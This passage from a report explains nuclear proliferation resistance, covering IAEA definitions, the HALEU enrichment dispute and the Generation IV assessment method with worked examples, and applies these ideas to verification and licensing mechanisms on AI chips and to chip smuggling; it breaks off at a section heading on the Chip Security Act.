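# Nuclear proliferation resistance as a model for misuse-resistant AI hardware and weights

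## What is proliferation resistance, and can technical design keep a state from making weapons?

In nuclear engineering, proliferation resistance is the goal of designing reactors, and the plants that make and handle their fuel, so that a country would find it hard to use them to make weapons. The goal exists because civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons share materials and equipment. Both need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split readily in a chain reaction, and a plant that prepares it for power stations can often prepare it for bombs. Material can also move from weapons to civilian use. In May 2026 the US government was planning to give reactor start-ups plutonium from old warheads, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*.

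AI chips and trained AI models are similarly dual-use, and some people want to make them harder to misuse by building some of the protection into the chip or model itself. Nuclear engineers have tried to do this with reactors since 1946, so their results give some idea of how much design can do to prevent misuse.

Most of the proliferation risk comes from two industrial processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight), and an enrichment plant raises that share to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors need. Further enrichment yields weapons material. International practice treats uranium at 20% or more as "highly enriched" and directly usable in weapons. Reprocessing recovers plutonium, which a running reactor makes from some of its uranium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel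 until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium out. Some countries do this to reuse the plutonium as fuel, but separated plutonium is also potential weapons material.

### The host state and everyone else

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. In 2002, experts at an IAEA workshop in Como, Italy, agreed on the definition of proliferation resistance that most later work uses. They defined it as the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes states from diverting nuclear material, producing it in secret or misusing technology to acquire nuclear explosives. Diversion means moving material or equipment from its declared use or place to a forbidden one. The experts deliberately chose the modest verb "impedes", but the US National Academies note in a glossary that readers often take "proliferation resistant"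 to mean "proliferation proof".

A companion term, physical protection, covers threats from everyone except the state. The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that develop new reactor types together, defines it in *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) as the characteristic that impedes theft and sabotage by terrorists, criminals and other outsiders. The "host state" in these definitions is the country where the plant stands.

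Outsiders and the host state call for different defences. An outsider has to get in, take something heavy or dangerous, and get away before the guards respond. The host state owns the plant or licenses its owner, commands the police, keeps the records, and can prepare for years under cover of a civilian programme. Fences and guards cannot stop a government that decides to take its own plutonium. A similar division exists in AI, where someone who has bought a chip or downloaded a model is in the host state's position because they already possess it.

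### Barriers in the physics and barriers from institutions

The IAEA's 2002 text also divides the barriers by origin, in wording that the chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces. Intrinsic features come from the system's technical design, including those that make an institution's work easier, such as a layout that lets inspectors count the fuel easily. Extrinsic measures come from what states decide and undertake.

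Low enrichment is an intrinsic feature. Fuel enriched to 3 to 5% cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a thief would need an enrichment plant to use it in a weapon, which is far beyond a terrorist group. A state without such a plant faces the same obstacle. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science*, that only a handful of countries control the technology, which stops most others from converting fresh reactor fuel into weapons material. Low enrichment barely delays a state that already enriches uranium. Such a state can start from any uranium, as Forsberg and Kadak (2025) observe in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*.

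The isotopic mix of plutonium gives less protection. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel contains isotopes that emit heat and stray neutrons, which make a weapon harder to design and less reliable. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory's position paper *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* accepts that a state with sophisticated weapons expertise could overcome these difficulties, and it therefore treats all plutonium as a threat to some degree. It also considers the mix largely irrelevant to theft, since stolen fissile material would be an unacceptable threat whatever its quality. A poor mix is therefore likely to cause a long delay only for a state without weapons expertise.

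The radiation from spent fuel protects it better against thieves than against states. The fuel is bulky, and workers normally handle it under several metres of water. A thief would have to move it without that shielding and then separate the plutonium by remote control. A state can build a shielded plant for this at considerable cost, and a state that reprocesses fuel commercially already has one. Once the plutonium is separated, the radiation barrier is gone, and the National Nuclear Laboratory concedes that accounting, inspection and guards must then provide more of the protection.

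Extrinsic measures, such as safeguards, also have gaps. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors can discover and report that material is missing, and the prospect of early discovery is supposed to deter states from diverting it. But inspectors cannot physically stop a government, so they are no further obstacle to one that is willing to get caught or that expels them. Safeguards also do not keep thieves out, though good accounts will reveal a theft sooner.

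Export controls let supplier countries refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment. They slow down a state that cannot build the equipment itself, but have little effect on one that has a capable industry or bought what it needed before the rules tightened. They also don't hinder a group that steals finished material, because it doesn't need the equipment.

Supply agreements attach conditions to a sale. According to Kemp and colleagues, in the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's civilian and military nuclear programmes, allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20% only in quantities too small for a weapon. Such conditions restrain a buyer who wants more deliveries. They have less effect on a state that has decided to do without further deliveries, but a cap on quantity still limits how much the state or a thief could take from one site.

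### Denatured material and the studies of 1980

The first official plan for controlling nuclear energy already relied on an intrinsic feature. The US State Department published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in March 1946. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote it for a committee led by Dean Acheson. The consultants wanted an international authority to own and run every "dangerous" activity, from uranium mines to plutonium production, and to leave "safe" activities to nations and companies. They warned that giving the authority a total monopoly might make the whole plan unachievable.

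They therefore needed power reactors that nations could safely run, and "denatured" material seemed to make this possible. Denaturing uranium or plutonium means mixing in another isotope of the same element that makes the material unsuitable for explosives but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the added isotope, because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

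The consultants had claimed less. They thought a nation that seized the material from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They said that only "dangerous" plants could make the fuel for "safe" reactors, so about half of all atomic power would have to stay in international hands. They admitted that "safeguards independent of the motivation of the operators" could not rule out weapons material in any atomic energy programme. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as techniques improved.

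Public discussion claimed more for denaturing than these cautions allowed, and the government corrected it within two weeks. On 9 April the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Two of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had sat on the board of consultants. The twelve wrote that a system of control "based solely on denaturing" could not provide adequate safety. Removing the denaturant would require a separation plant, and they estimated that building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A nation that already had the plant would need only some months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

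The delay therefore depended on knowing what other plants a country had, which could not be determined from any property of the material. The consultants proposed international ownership, because an inspector can more easily spot an operation that should not exist than misuse inside a lawful one. Governments never agreed to it. Today's safeguards mostly cover plants owned by nations or their companies, an arrangement the consultants had thought inspection alone could not make secure.

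Two large studies examined the question again at the end of the 1970s. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) involved experts from dozens of countries, and the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP) was the US government's own comparison of reactors and fuel cycles. Both finished in 1980, and neither found a technical arrangement that could stop a determined state from making weapons. This result was broader than the 1946 statement, in which the twelve scientists had judged one technique, because INFCE and NASAP compared whole systems, from the mine to waste disposal.

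### The dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium

Low enrichment is a barrier with a numerical threshold, but that threshold is now in dispute. Generations of nuclear professionals have treated 20% enrichment as the point where uranium becomes usable in weapons. Many designers of small and advanced reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel but stays below 20%, and most of them favour 19.75%. Kemp and colleagues estimated that the practical limit is nearer 12%, and warned that a single new reactor might hold enough HALEU for a weapon.

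Kemp and colleagues trace the 20% line to studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1954. After those studies, the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was unusable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10 and 20% was usable if there was enough of it, so it capped the quantities for export. A further study in the mid-1960s led the Commission to exempt uranium below 20% from its domestic security rules, whatever the quantity, and its successor as regulator adopted the 20% line too in 1979. The reasons are still secret. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators had small research reactors in mind and expected an industry running on plutonium, which would have made HALEU seem a minor worry. If this history is right, the original limits depended on both enrichment and quantity, and the domestic rules kept only the enrichment limit.

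They asked Congress to order a new, independently checked review by weapons-laboratory experts, and proposed keeping the enrichment of power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12%. If reactors kept using more highly enriched fuel, operators would have to guard large amounts of it as strictly as plutonium.

In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) found this unconvincing. They doubted that the simple formula behind the 12% estimate applies to such material. They also thought the article had selectively quoted J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons theory at Los Alamos. Mark told Congress in 1984 that such a weapon was possible to imagine on paper, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous".

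Cosgrove and Read's objection about cost is harder to answer. The *Science* article had predicted "only modest economic consequences" from a lower threshold, citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read replied that some small high-temperature reactors would become unviable. Fast reactors, which need a higher concentration of fissile material, would become impossible or have to run on plutonium, and it is doubtful whether that would reduce the risk of proliferation.

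The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, based much of its reply on institutions. It wrote that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that any new threshold should come from international consultation through the IAEA. Kemp, Lyman and their co-author Frank von Hippel objected in *Science* in January 2025 that the existing standards date from a time when research reactors used HALEU only in small quantities, as Maize recounts in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. Their argument is stronger. The new reactors need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes, according to Lyman (2025) in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, so a good record with small stocks is weak evidence about the risk at this scale.

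Some of the disagreement comes from considering different adversaries. Forsberg and Kadak studied HALEU in the form of tiny coated particles set in graphite, and concluded that non-state groups could not turn it into metal, which would take more than ten chemical steps in sequence. They are also unsure that anyone could build a weapon from HALEU without enriching it further, which is what they expect a state that wanted weapons to do. Under the Como definition, their best evidence concerns physical protection. For the host state, they argue that HALEU adds little if the country can already enrich uranium. That argument does not cover a country that buys HALEU and has no enrichment plant, for which the 12% estimate matters a great deal.

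Outsiders cannot settle that estimate. Cosgrove and Read say the difficulty is nearly impossible to quantify without classified information, and they support a review but reject the presumption that it should lead to a lower limit. In January 2025, the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, responded to both camps. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, wrote that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, and that the government's existing evaluations were largely classified. No such report appears to have been published by December 2026. Meanwhile, the build-up of HALEU has continued. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in August 2026 that the Department of Energy had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies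 to build production capacity.

### What engineers expect of design

The National Nuclear Laboratory states that "there is no system which is completely proliferation resistant". It argues for intrinsic features because they delay a state and make its work easier to detect. A state that wants plutonium from spent fuel must build and run a large, complicated plant, which costs money and takes time. The plant also gives off physical, chemical and radiological traces that inspectors may pick up. Stopping the state still depends on inspectors looking for those traces and on other governments acting on what they find before the state finishes.

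A basic principle for designers in the IAEA's project on innovative reactors is that intrinsic features and extrinsic measures are both essential, and "neither shall be considered sufficient by itself". The Generation IV International Forum built its assessment method to study how the two work together. The method estimates, among other things, how much time a proliferator would need with a given design and how likely detection would be.

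## How does the Generation IV method assess proliferation resistance?

The Generation IV International Forum coordinates research on six types of advanced reactor and the plants that supply and handle their fuel. According to the *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2015), by France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, the US Department of Energy set up the Forum in 2000 because forecasters expected uranium to run short this century. The Forum chose the six from more than a hundred systems that member countries proposed. One of its goals was to make these systems "the least desirable route" to weapons material, but it had no accepted way to measure this, so it formed a working group in December 2002 to develop one.

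The group released its method publicly in 2006 as Revision 5 and updated it in September 2011 as Revision 6. In 2022, Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues still described Revision 6 as current in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers*, and the group does not appear to have published a later revision as of December 2026. The method also covers physical protection, for which it has separate threats and three separate measures.

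### From threat to pathway

An assessment starts with a description of the state that the system has to resist. The Generation IV International Forum assumes a country that has no nuclear weapons, controls the plant and has accepted international safeguards. Analysts then specify the country's skills, money, uranium and industry, and the kind of arsenal it wants. They usually end the analysis at its first weapon. The method considers four kinds of threat from the state:

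- It secretly diverts material from a declared plant.
- It secretly misuses a declared plant, for example by irradiating undeclared uranium in a power reactor to make plutonium.
- It openly diverts material or misuses a plant and accepts that others will notice, which analysts call breakout.
- It builds a secret plant to make weapons material, possibly by copying a declared one.

The method does not estimate how likely a state is to attempt any of these. It assesses only how the system would respond if a particular kind of state made a particular attempt. The working group leaves estimates of likelihood to national bodies that evaluate threats, and it tells analysts to report each threat separately because they have no probabilities for combining them. A reactor can therefore get the same result in a country that wants weapons as in an equally capable country that does not.

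Analysts next split the system into elements, such as a reactor, a fuel store, a reprocessing plant and the transport between them. In each element they look for targets, which can be material to divert, equipment to misuse or technology to copy. They have to include waste that normally contains very little fissile material, because an operator could hide extra material in it.

For each target, the analysts trace the pathways a state could follow. A complete pathway includes acquiring the material, processing it into a form usable in weapons, and fabricating the weapon, although most assessments do not study fabrication in detail. Some steps take place inside the declared system and others in secret plants elsewhere. Early in a design, analysts may describe a pathway in only a few steps, which they divide further as the designers settle more details. The number of pathways grows quickly,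 so analysts select representative ones.

### The six measures

Analysts describe each pathway by six measures, four of which depend mainly on intrinsic features. Proliferation technical difficulty is how hard the pathway is because of the technical sophistication and materials-handling ability it requires. Proliferation cost is the money and staff needed to overcome the technical barriers, and proliferation time is the minimum time needed to do so. Fissile material type ranks the material by its usefulness in nuclear explosives.

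The other two measures also depend on extrinsic measures such as safeguards. Detection probability is the cumulative chance that someone detects the pathway. Detection resource efficiency is how efficiently inspectors use staff, equipment and money to apply safeguards to the system.

The Generation IV International Forum suggests a scale for each measure and divides it into five bins. A system in the "very low" bin has very little resistance on that measure.

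| Measure and example scale | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty: chance that the pathway fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Cost: yearly cost as a share of the military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | over 100% |
| Time: from the first action to completion | 0–3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | over 30 years |
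| Material type | highly enriched uranium | weapons-grade plutonium | reactor-grade plutonium | deep-burn plutonium | low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability: chance that safeguards detect the pathway | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Detection resource efficiency: gigawatt-years of capacity per person-day of inspection | under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | over 0.3 |

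Several of these scales depend on the state as well as the reactor. For cost, the working group suggests assuming a military budget of around $2 billion a year for a country that has only reactors, and $20 billion for one that also has other fuel-cycle plants. A weapons programme costing $400 million a year would take 20% of the smaller budget, which counts as "low" resistance, but 2% of the larger one, which counts as "very low".

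The ranking of materials reflects what a state would prefer for its first few weapons, not which materials are usable. Deep-burn plutonium, which contains many unwanted isotopes after its long use in reactors, ranks "high" in resistance, but the working group warns that a state could still use it in a weapon. The low-enriched uranium in the top bin is nominally 5% enriched, so HALEU at 19.75% has no bin and analysts have to interpolate. An analyst who accepts the 12% limit that Kemp and colleagues estimated would probably rank HALEU lower than one who accepts the traditional 20% line.

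### A worked example

An invented pathway shows how analysts combine the estimates. Suppose a state has to divert spent fuel, separate the plutonium in a hidden plant and turn it into metal. The chances of technical failure are 10%, 50% and 10%, and each step fails or succeeds independently of the others. The state succeeds only if all three steps work, so the chance that the pathway fails is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 59.5%

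That is "medium" technical difficulty. Now suppose a more skilled state, with experience of reprocessing, fails at the separation step only 2% of the time:

1 − (0.9 × 0.98 × 0.9) = 20.6%

The result drops to "low", though the reactor design is the same. The working group expects technical difficulty to fall over time in any case, as states learn.

Detection probability follows the same formula. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion and a 10% chance of detecting each later step, they detect the pathway 59.5% of the time, which is again "medium". Better inspection at the reactor might raise the first figure to 90%:

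1 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 91.9%

Detection probability is now "high", but technical difficulty has not changed. The improvement comes from the inspectors, although a reactor designer could have made their work easier.

In practice, the steps are rarely fully independent. If a shortage of trained chemists caused all the technical failures in the first calculation, those failures would tend to happen together, and the total could be as low as 50%. For detection, the working group also tells analysts to state the time period they have in mind.

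### Comparing pathways

The Generation IV International Forum does not combine the six measures into one score. Doing so would require weighting each measure, and the weights would depend on what the state wants. A state that plans to break out openly cares little about detection, while one that fears sanctions may care a great deal.

Analysts compare the pathways measure by measure and set aside any that is worse for the state than another on at least one measure and better on none. In the working group's sample comparison, one pathway matches another on four measures but takes longer and is slightly more likely to be detected, so a state would have no reason to choose it. The pathway that safeguards would be most likely to detect stays in the comparison because it is technically easier than two of the others and quicker than the third. The group calls the remaining pathways the "efficient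 frontier", and choosing among them requires a judgement about the state's priorities.

### The sodium fast reactor case study

In 2007 and 2008 the working group tried the method on a hypothetical system. *Implications for advanced safeguards derived from PR&PP case study results* describes the system as four medium-sized sodium-cooled fast reactors on one site with a dry fuel store and a reprocessing plant. According to the Generation IV International Forum (2011), the aims included demonstrating the method on an entire system and confirming that it works at different levels of design detail. The study covered diversion, misuse, breakout and theft.

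The main lessons were about how to run an assessment. The group concluded that qualitative analysis gives valuable results even for a preliminary design, that analysts need access to experts on both the design and the safeguards, and that the method needed more standardisation. Analysts also had to assume details the designers had not yet settled, such as how long a door would delay an intruder. The group realised that these assumptions could become requirements for the later design if analysts wrote them down.

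The study showed that analysts could apply the method to a whole system. The accuracy of their estimates could not be tested, because the reactor was hypothetical and there were no real diversion attempts to compare them with.

### The white papers on six reactor types

The working group and the reactor designers also wrote a white paper on each of the six reactor types. They published the first set in 2011 and updated it in 2021 and 2022. The papers are qualitative overviews and do not rank the six designs.

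Cipiti and colleagues report that several designs make the fuel hard to reach or the plutonium hard to separate. Lead-cooled fast reactors keep the core sealed during operation, and their fuel cycle needs no enrichment plant. The fuel cycle for gas-cooled fast reactors extracts plutonium together with other heavy elements, so it never produces plutonium alone. Supercritical water reactors, which run on water at very high temperature and pressure, are similar enough to today's reactors that inspectors can use similar safeguards.

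Some sodium-cooled fast reactor designs raise a more specific concern because they surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium, in which the reactor can produce high-quality plutonium. The white paper proposes adding other heavy elements to the blanket to make this plutonium less attractive for weapons, and relying on existing safeguards to detect misuse.

Two of the reactor types make diversion harder but also complicate inspection. Some very-high-temperature reactors use fuel pebbles, which are small balls. A state would have to divert 50,000 to 100,000 of them to obtain a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). But inspectors would struggle to track every pebble. Liquid fuel in molten salt reactors is dilute and intensely radioactive, which makes it hard to steal or process. But inspectors cannot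 count a liquid item by item, so the designs that process their fuel on site need the strictest accounting of all.

The example scale for detection resource efficiency handles such cases badly. The Generation IV International Forum acknowledges that a pebble-bed reactor can score poorly on it because the reactor has a large number of fuel items, even though that number also makes diversion difficult.

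The timing of an assessment also matters because, as a design matures, analysts can say more about it but designers have less room to act on the advice. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology* (2018) explains that the designs behind the first white papers had only enough detail for a high-level evaluation, but that designers could still change them.

### Expert judgement and arbitrary bins

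In the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a committee of US experts reviewed six assessment methods, including this one. The committee considered the general approach sound and the usual measures reasonable. Its main technical objection was that the scores look like the output of an objective model but come from experts' opinions.

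Revision 6 had already warned that informal judgements are often biased. It describes a formal procedure in which four to six experts fill in a questionnaire, comment on drafts and then meet to discuss their disagreements with a trained facilitator. The National Research Council found this insufficient, partly because the experts still give their estimates through a survey. It preferred the practice of US regulators, in which experts explain their reasoning to one another and can revise their views. The closing meeting partly answers this objection. A bigger weakness is that the formal procedure is optional, so an assessment can follow the method and still rest on informal opinion.

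The committee also found no quantitative analysis of uncertainty in the examples it saw, although the method calls for one. Omitting it can change a result. In the worked example, if experts could say only that the separation step fails between 2% and 50% of the time, the pathway's technical difficulty would range from "low" to "medium".

The boundaries between the bins are also a matter of choice. A 26% chance of failure and a 74% chance are both "medium", while 24% is "low". The working group responds that the scales are only examples and that the labels are for comparing pathways, not for judging a technology. It made the middle bin widest because it expects the most uncertainty there. This is a fair defence of the method, but two teams using different scales may not be able to compare their results.

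In *Proliferation resistance analysis of Offshore Floating Nuclear Power Plant*, Hara and Sagara (2025) applied the method but replaced its scale for material type, which did not distinguish well between newer fuels. Plutonium from ordinary spent uranium fuel was "medium" on the original scale and "low" on theirs. They also added a seventh measure, for how often operators move the fuel, and took the highest score on any measure as the overall result.

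On this basis they found no significant difference between floating plants and plants on land. But one way of diverting fuel, leaving it in a cask declared empty, scored "very low" on detection and still scored "high" overall, because operators rarely moved that fuel. Their overall score therefore hid the kind of weakness that the Forum's separate measures are meant to reveal.

### Use by policymakers

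The National Research Council found that policymakers had rarely used any of these methods. They usually asked a team of specialists to study the country and technology in question. Officials worried that a formal method might bind them to its result. Some also disliked single scores, an objection that does not apply to the Generation IV method. More seriously, policymakers said the methods had not revealed any important problems they did not already know about.

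The committee learned of only two cases in which such a method had played a part in US policy, and both involved the Generation IV method. In one, the Department of Energy compared future fuel cycles for an international nuclear energy initiative, but the assessment did not identify a preferred option. The other concerned pyroprocessing, a way of reprocessing spent fuel that South Korea wanted to use. The United States had originally decided not to classify pyroprocessing as reprocessing. As the National Research Council recounts, a later assessment found that it was hardly more resistant to proliferation than conventional reprocessing, and US officials used this finding to help justify a change of policy, which South Korea disputed. The case suggests that the method can affect policy when a government faces a specific choice between technologies.

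The working group does not appear to have published a direct reply to the review. Revision 6 came out two years before the review and is still the current version, so the expert-consultation procedure the committee criticised remains in place. In *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology* (2016), the group pointed to uses of the method by national and international bodies outside the Forum, acknowledged difficulties in applying it efficiently, and set out plans to make it accessible to more people.

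The committee did not support a new research programme to develop such methods further. It recommended that the US government ask a short set of general questions about each new fuel cycle early on, and examine it in more detail as the design matures. The updated white papers are fairly close to this advice. They cover the same topics for every reactor type, and the working group revised them after the designs changed.

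## Which controls on AI chips work like nuclear barriers?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often focus on computing power, or "compute". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) include an appendix on the "compute-uranium analogy", which compares AI training to uranium enrichment. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold. Regulators can also count chips. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they often need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. A few companies also dominate key steps of chip production.

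*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and institutions. The works cover the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Several borrow from non-proliferation policy, for instance by treating the chip supply chain as the equivalent of fissile material. None of the four areas is specifically about assessing an engineering design, which is the purpose of the Generation IV method.

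Critics of borrowing nuclear policies for AI object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Three hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware that reports on or limits how people use the chip. Three examples show the range of proposals.

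**Location verification** checks that a chip is in the country or region where it is supposed to be. In the leading version, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a random number and records how long the reply takes. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip.

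The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent 5 milliseconds travelling each way on average, so the chip is within:

5 × 200 = 1,000 km

Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, and nothing travels faster. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses this limit instead of the speed of light in fibre, so a 10-millisecond reply places the chip within 1,500 km. Either limit is enough to tell some countries apart. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, or at least 26 by ordinary fibre, and a 10-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen.

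A 30-millisecond reply proves much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. Using several landmarks helps, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Someone who wants to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

That guarantee depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that an adversary with physical access could extract the key, and another device might then respond in the chip's place. The paper proposes identifying each chip by the physical characteristics of its hardware instead.

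**Operating licences** control whether a chip works at all. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number and covers a fixed amount of use. The chip checks the signature and runs until the allowance is used up. It then needs a new licence for a new number, so old licences can't be reused. In James Petrie's design for an embedded off-switch, thousands of small copies of this lock sit throughout the chip, so disabling one achieves very little.

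**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, which Petrie and others have also proposed, are more ambitious. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip and checks its work against a set of signed rules. It can block anything that breaks the rules or issue a signed statement that the chip complied. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. Because the rules are software, the parties to an agreement could change them without replacing the chip.

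### Which parts are intrinsic?

The IAEA wrote its definitions of intrinsic features and extrinsic measures for nuclear energy systems, but they can also apply to chips. The secret key, the licence lock, the guarantee processor and the enclosure are intrinsic features, because they are part of the chip's engineering. Export controls, inspections and chip registries are extrinsic measures.

Each mechanism needs an institution behind it. A landmark server can establish that a chip is near Singapore, but someone must have recorded where the chip is supposed to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) therefore recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry. An operating licence needs an authority to decide who gets one, and a guarantee processor needs someone to write its rules.

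The speed of light is the only barrier here that is physical in the way low enrichment is. It limits false claims about where a chip is but doesn't affect what the chip computes.

A chip's owner physically possesses it, as a host state does its reactor. The owner also controls the building and the network connection, and can employ engineers to study the chip indefinitely. The mechanism therefore needs tamper resistance, the ability to survive deliberate attempts to remove it by someone who possesses the chip.

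The comparison fits smuggled chips less well, because their buyer has declared nothing and accepted no inspections. That buyer is more like a state with a secret nuclear plant.

### Smuggling and the case for location checks

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the smuggling that investigators have detected.

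Smugglers benefit from a long supply chain. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

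The most thorough assessment of location verification is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which they call "ping-based", met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security.

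The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. He still considers inspections a useful supplement because someone has to follow up when a check fails.

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, whereas CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, much as the IAEA is separate from the plant operators it inspects.

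CSET found that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles of fibre adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, so small network delays can hide the difference between neighbouring data centres. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, and no one can know in advance how many smugglers the extra costs would deter.

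### One smuggled chip, six measures

The six measures of the Generation IV method can be applied to a simple pathway in which a shell company in Southeast Asia buys servers from a reseller, ships them to China, and sells them to a firm that installs them in its data centre. The ratings below are illustrative judgements and do not come from a published assessment.

| Measure | Export controls only | Ping-based checks added | Operating licences added instead |
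|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Very low, since the buyer installs ordinary servers | Still very low to run the chip, higher to hide its location | Depends on the lock's tamper resistance |
| Cost | Middlemen and a mark-up | Also the cost of evading checks | Also the cost of defeating locks |
| Time | Probably weeks or months | Little change | Possibly much longer |
| Material type, read as chip performance | Full performance | Full performance | None without a licence, unless the lock fails |
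| Detection probability | Low | Medium to high | Higher if the authority checks who is asking for licences |
| Detection resource efficiency | Low, since inspectors must visit sites | Higher, according to CSET's simulations | Unclear |

The detection ratings follow from the same formula as in the nuclear example. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of noticing the purchase and a 10% chance of noticing the shipment. Their overall chance of detecting the pathway is:

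1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

On the Generation IV scale, that is "low". If a ping-based check then flags the chip 80% of the time, the total becomes:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 83.8%

Detection is now "high". But a well-funded buyer might defeat the check so often that it flags the chip only 20% of the time:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 35.2%

That is "medium". The result depends heavily on tamper resistance, which is the number that outsiders are least able to estimate.

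A location check that detects a chip in China doesn't stop it from running, but it gives investigators a reason to visit the shell company and may stop the company's next order. In this respect it works like nuclear safeguards. An operating licence works more like fuel supply, because the owner must return regularly to a supplier, who can refuse.

Some of the nuclear scales do not fit AI chips. The cost scale uses a share of the military budget, which means little for a company buying servers. The time scale rates a delay of three months to a year as "low" resistance, which suits plutonium because it keeps its military value for decades. Newer chips soon overtake older ones, so even a one-year delay could matter to an AI developer. The method would need new scales before anyone could use it to make decisions about chips.

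### The Chip Security Act

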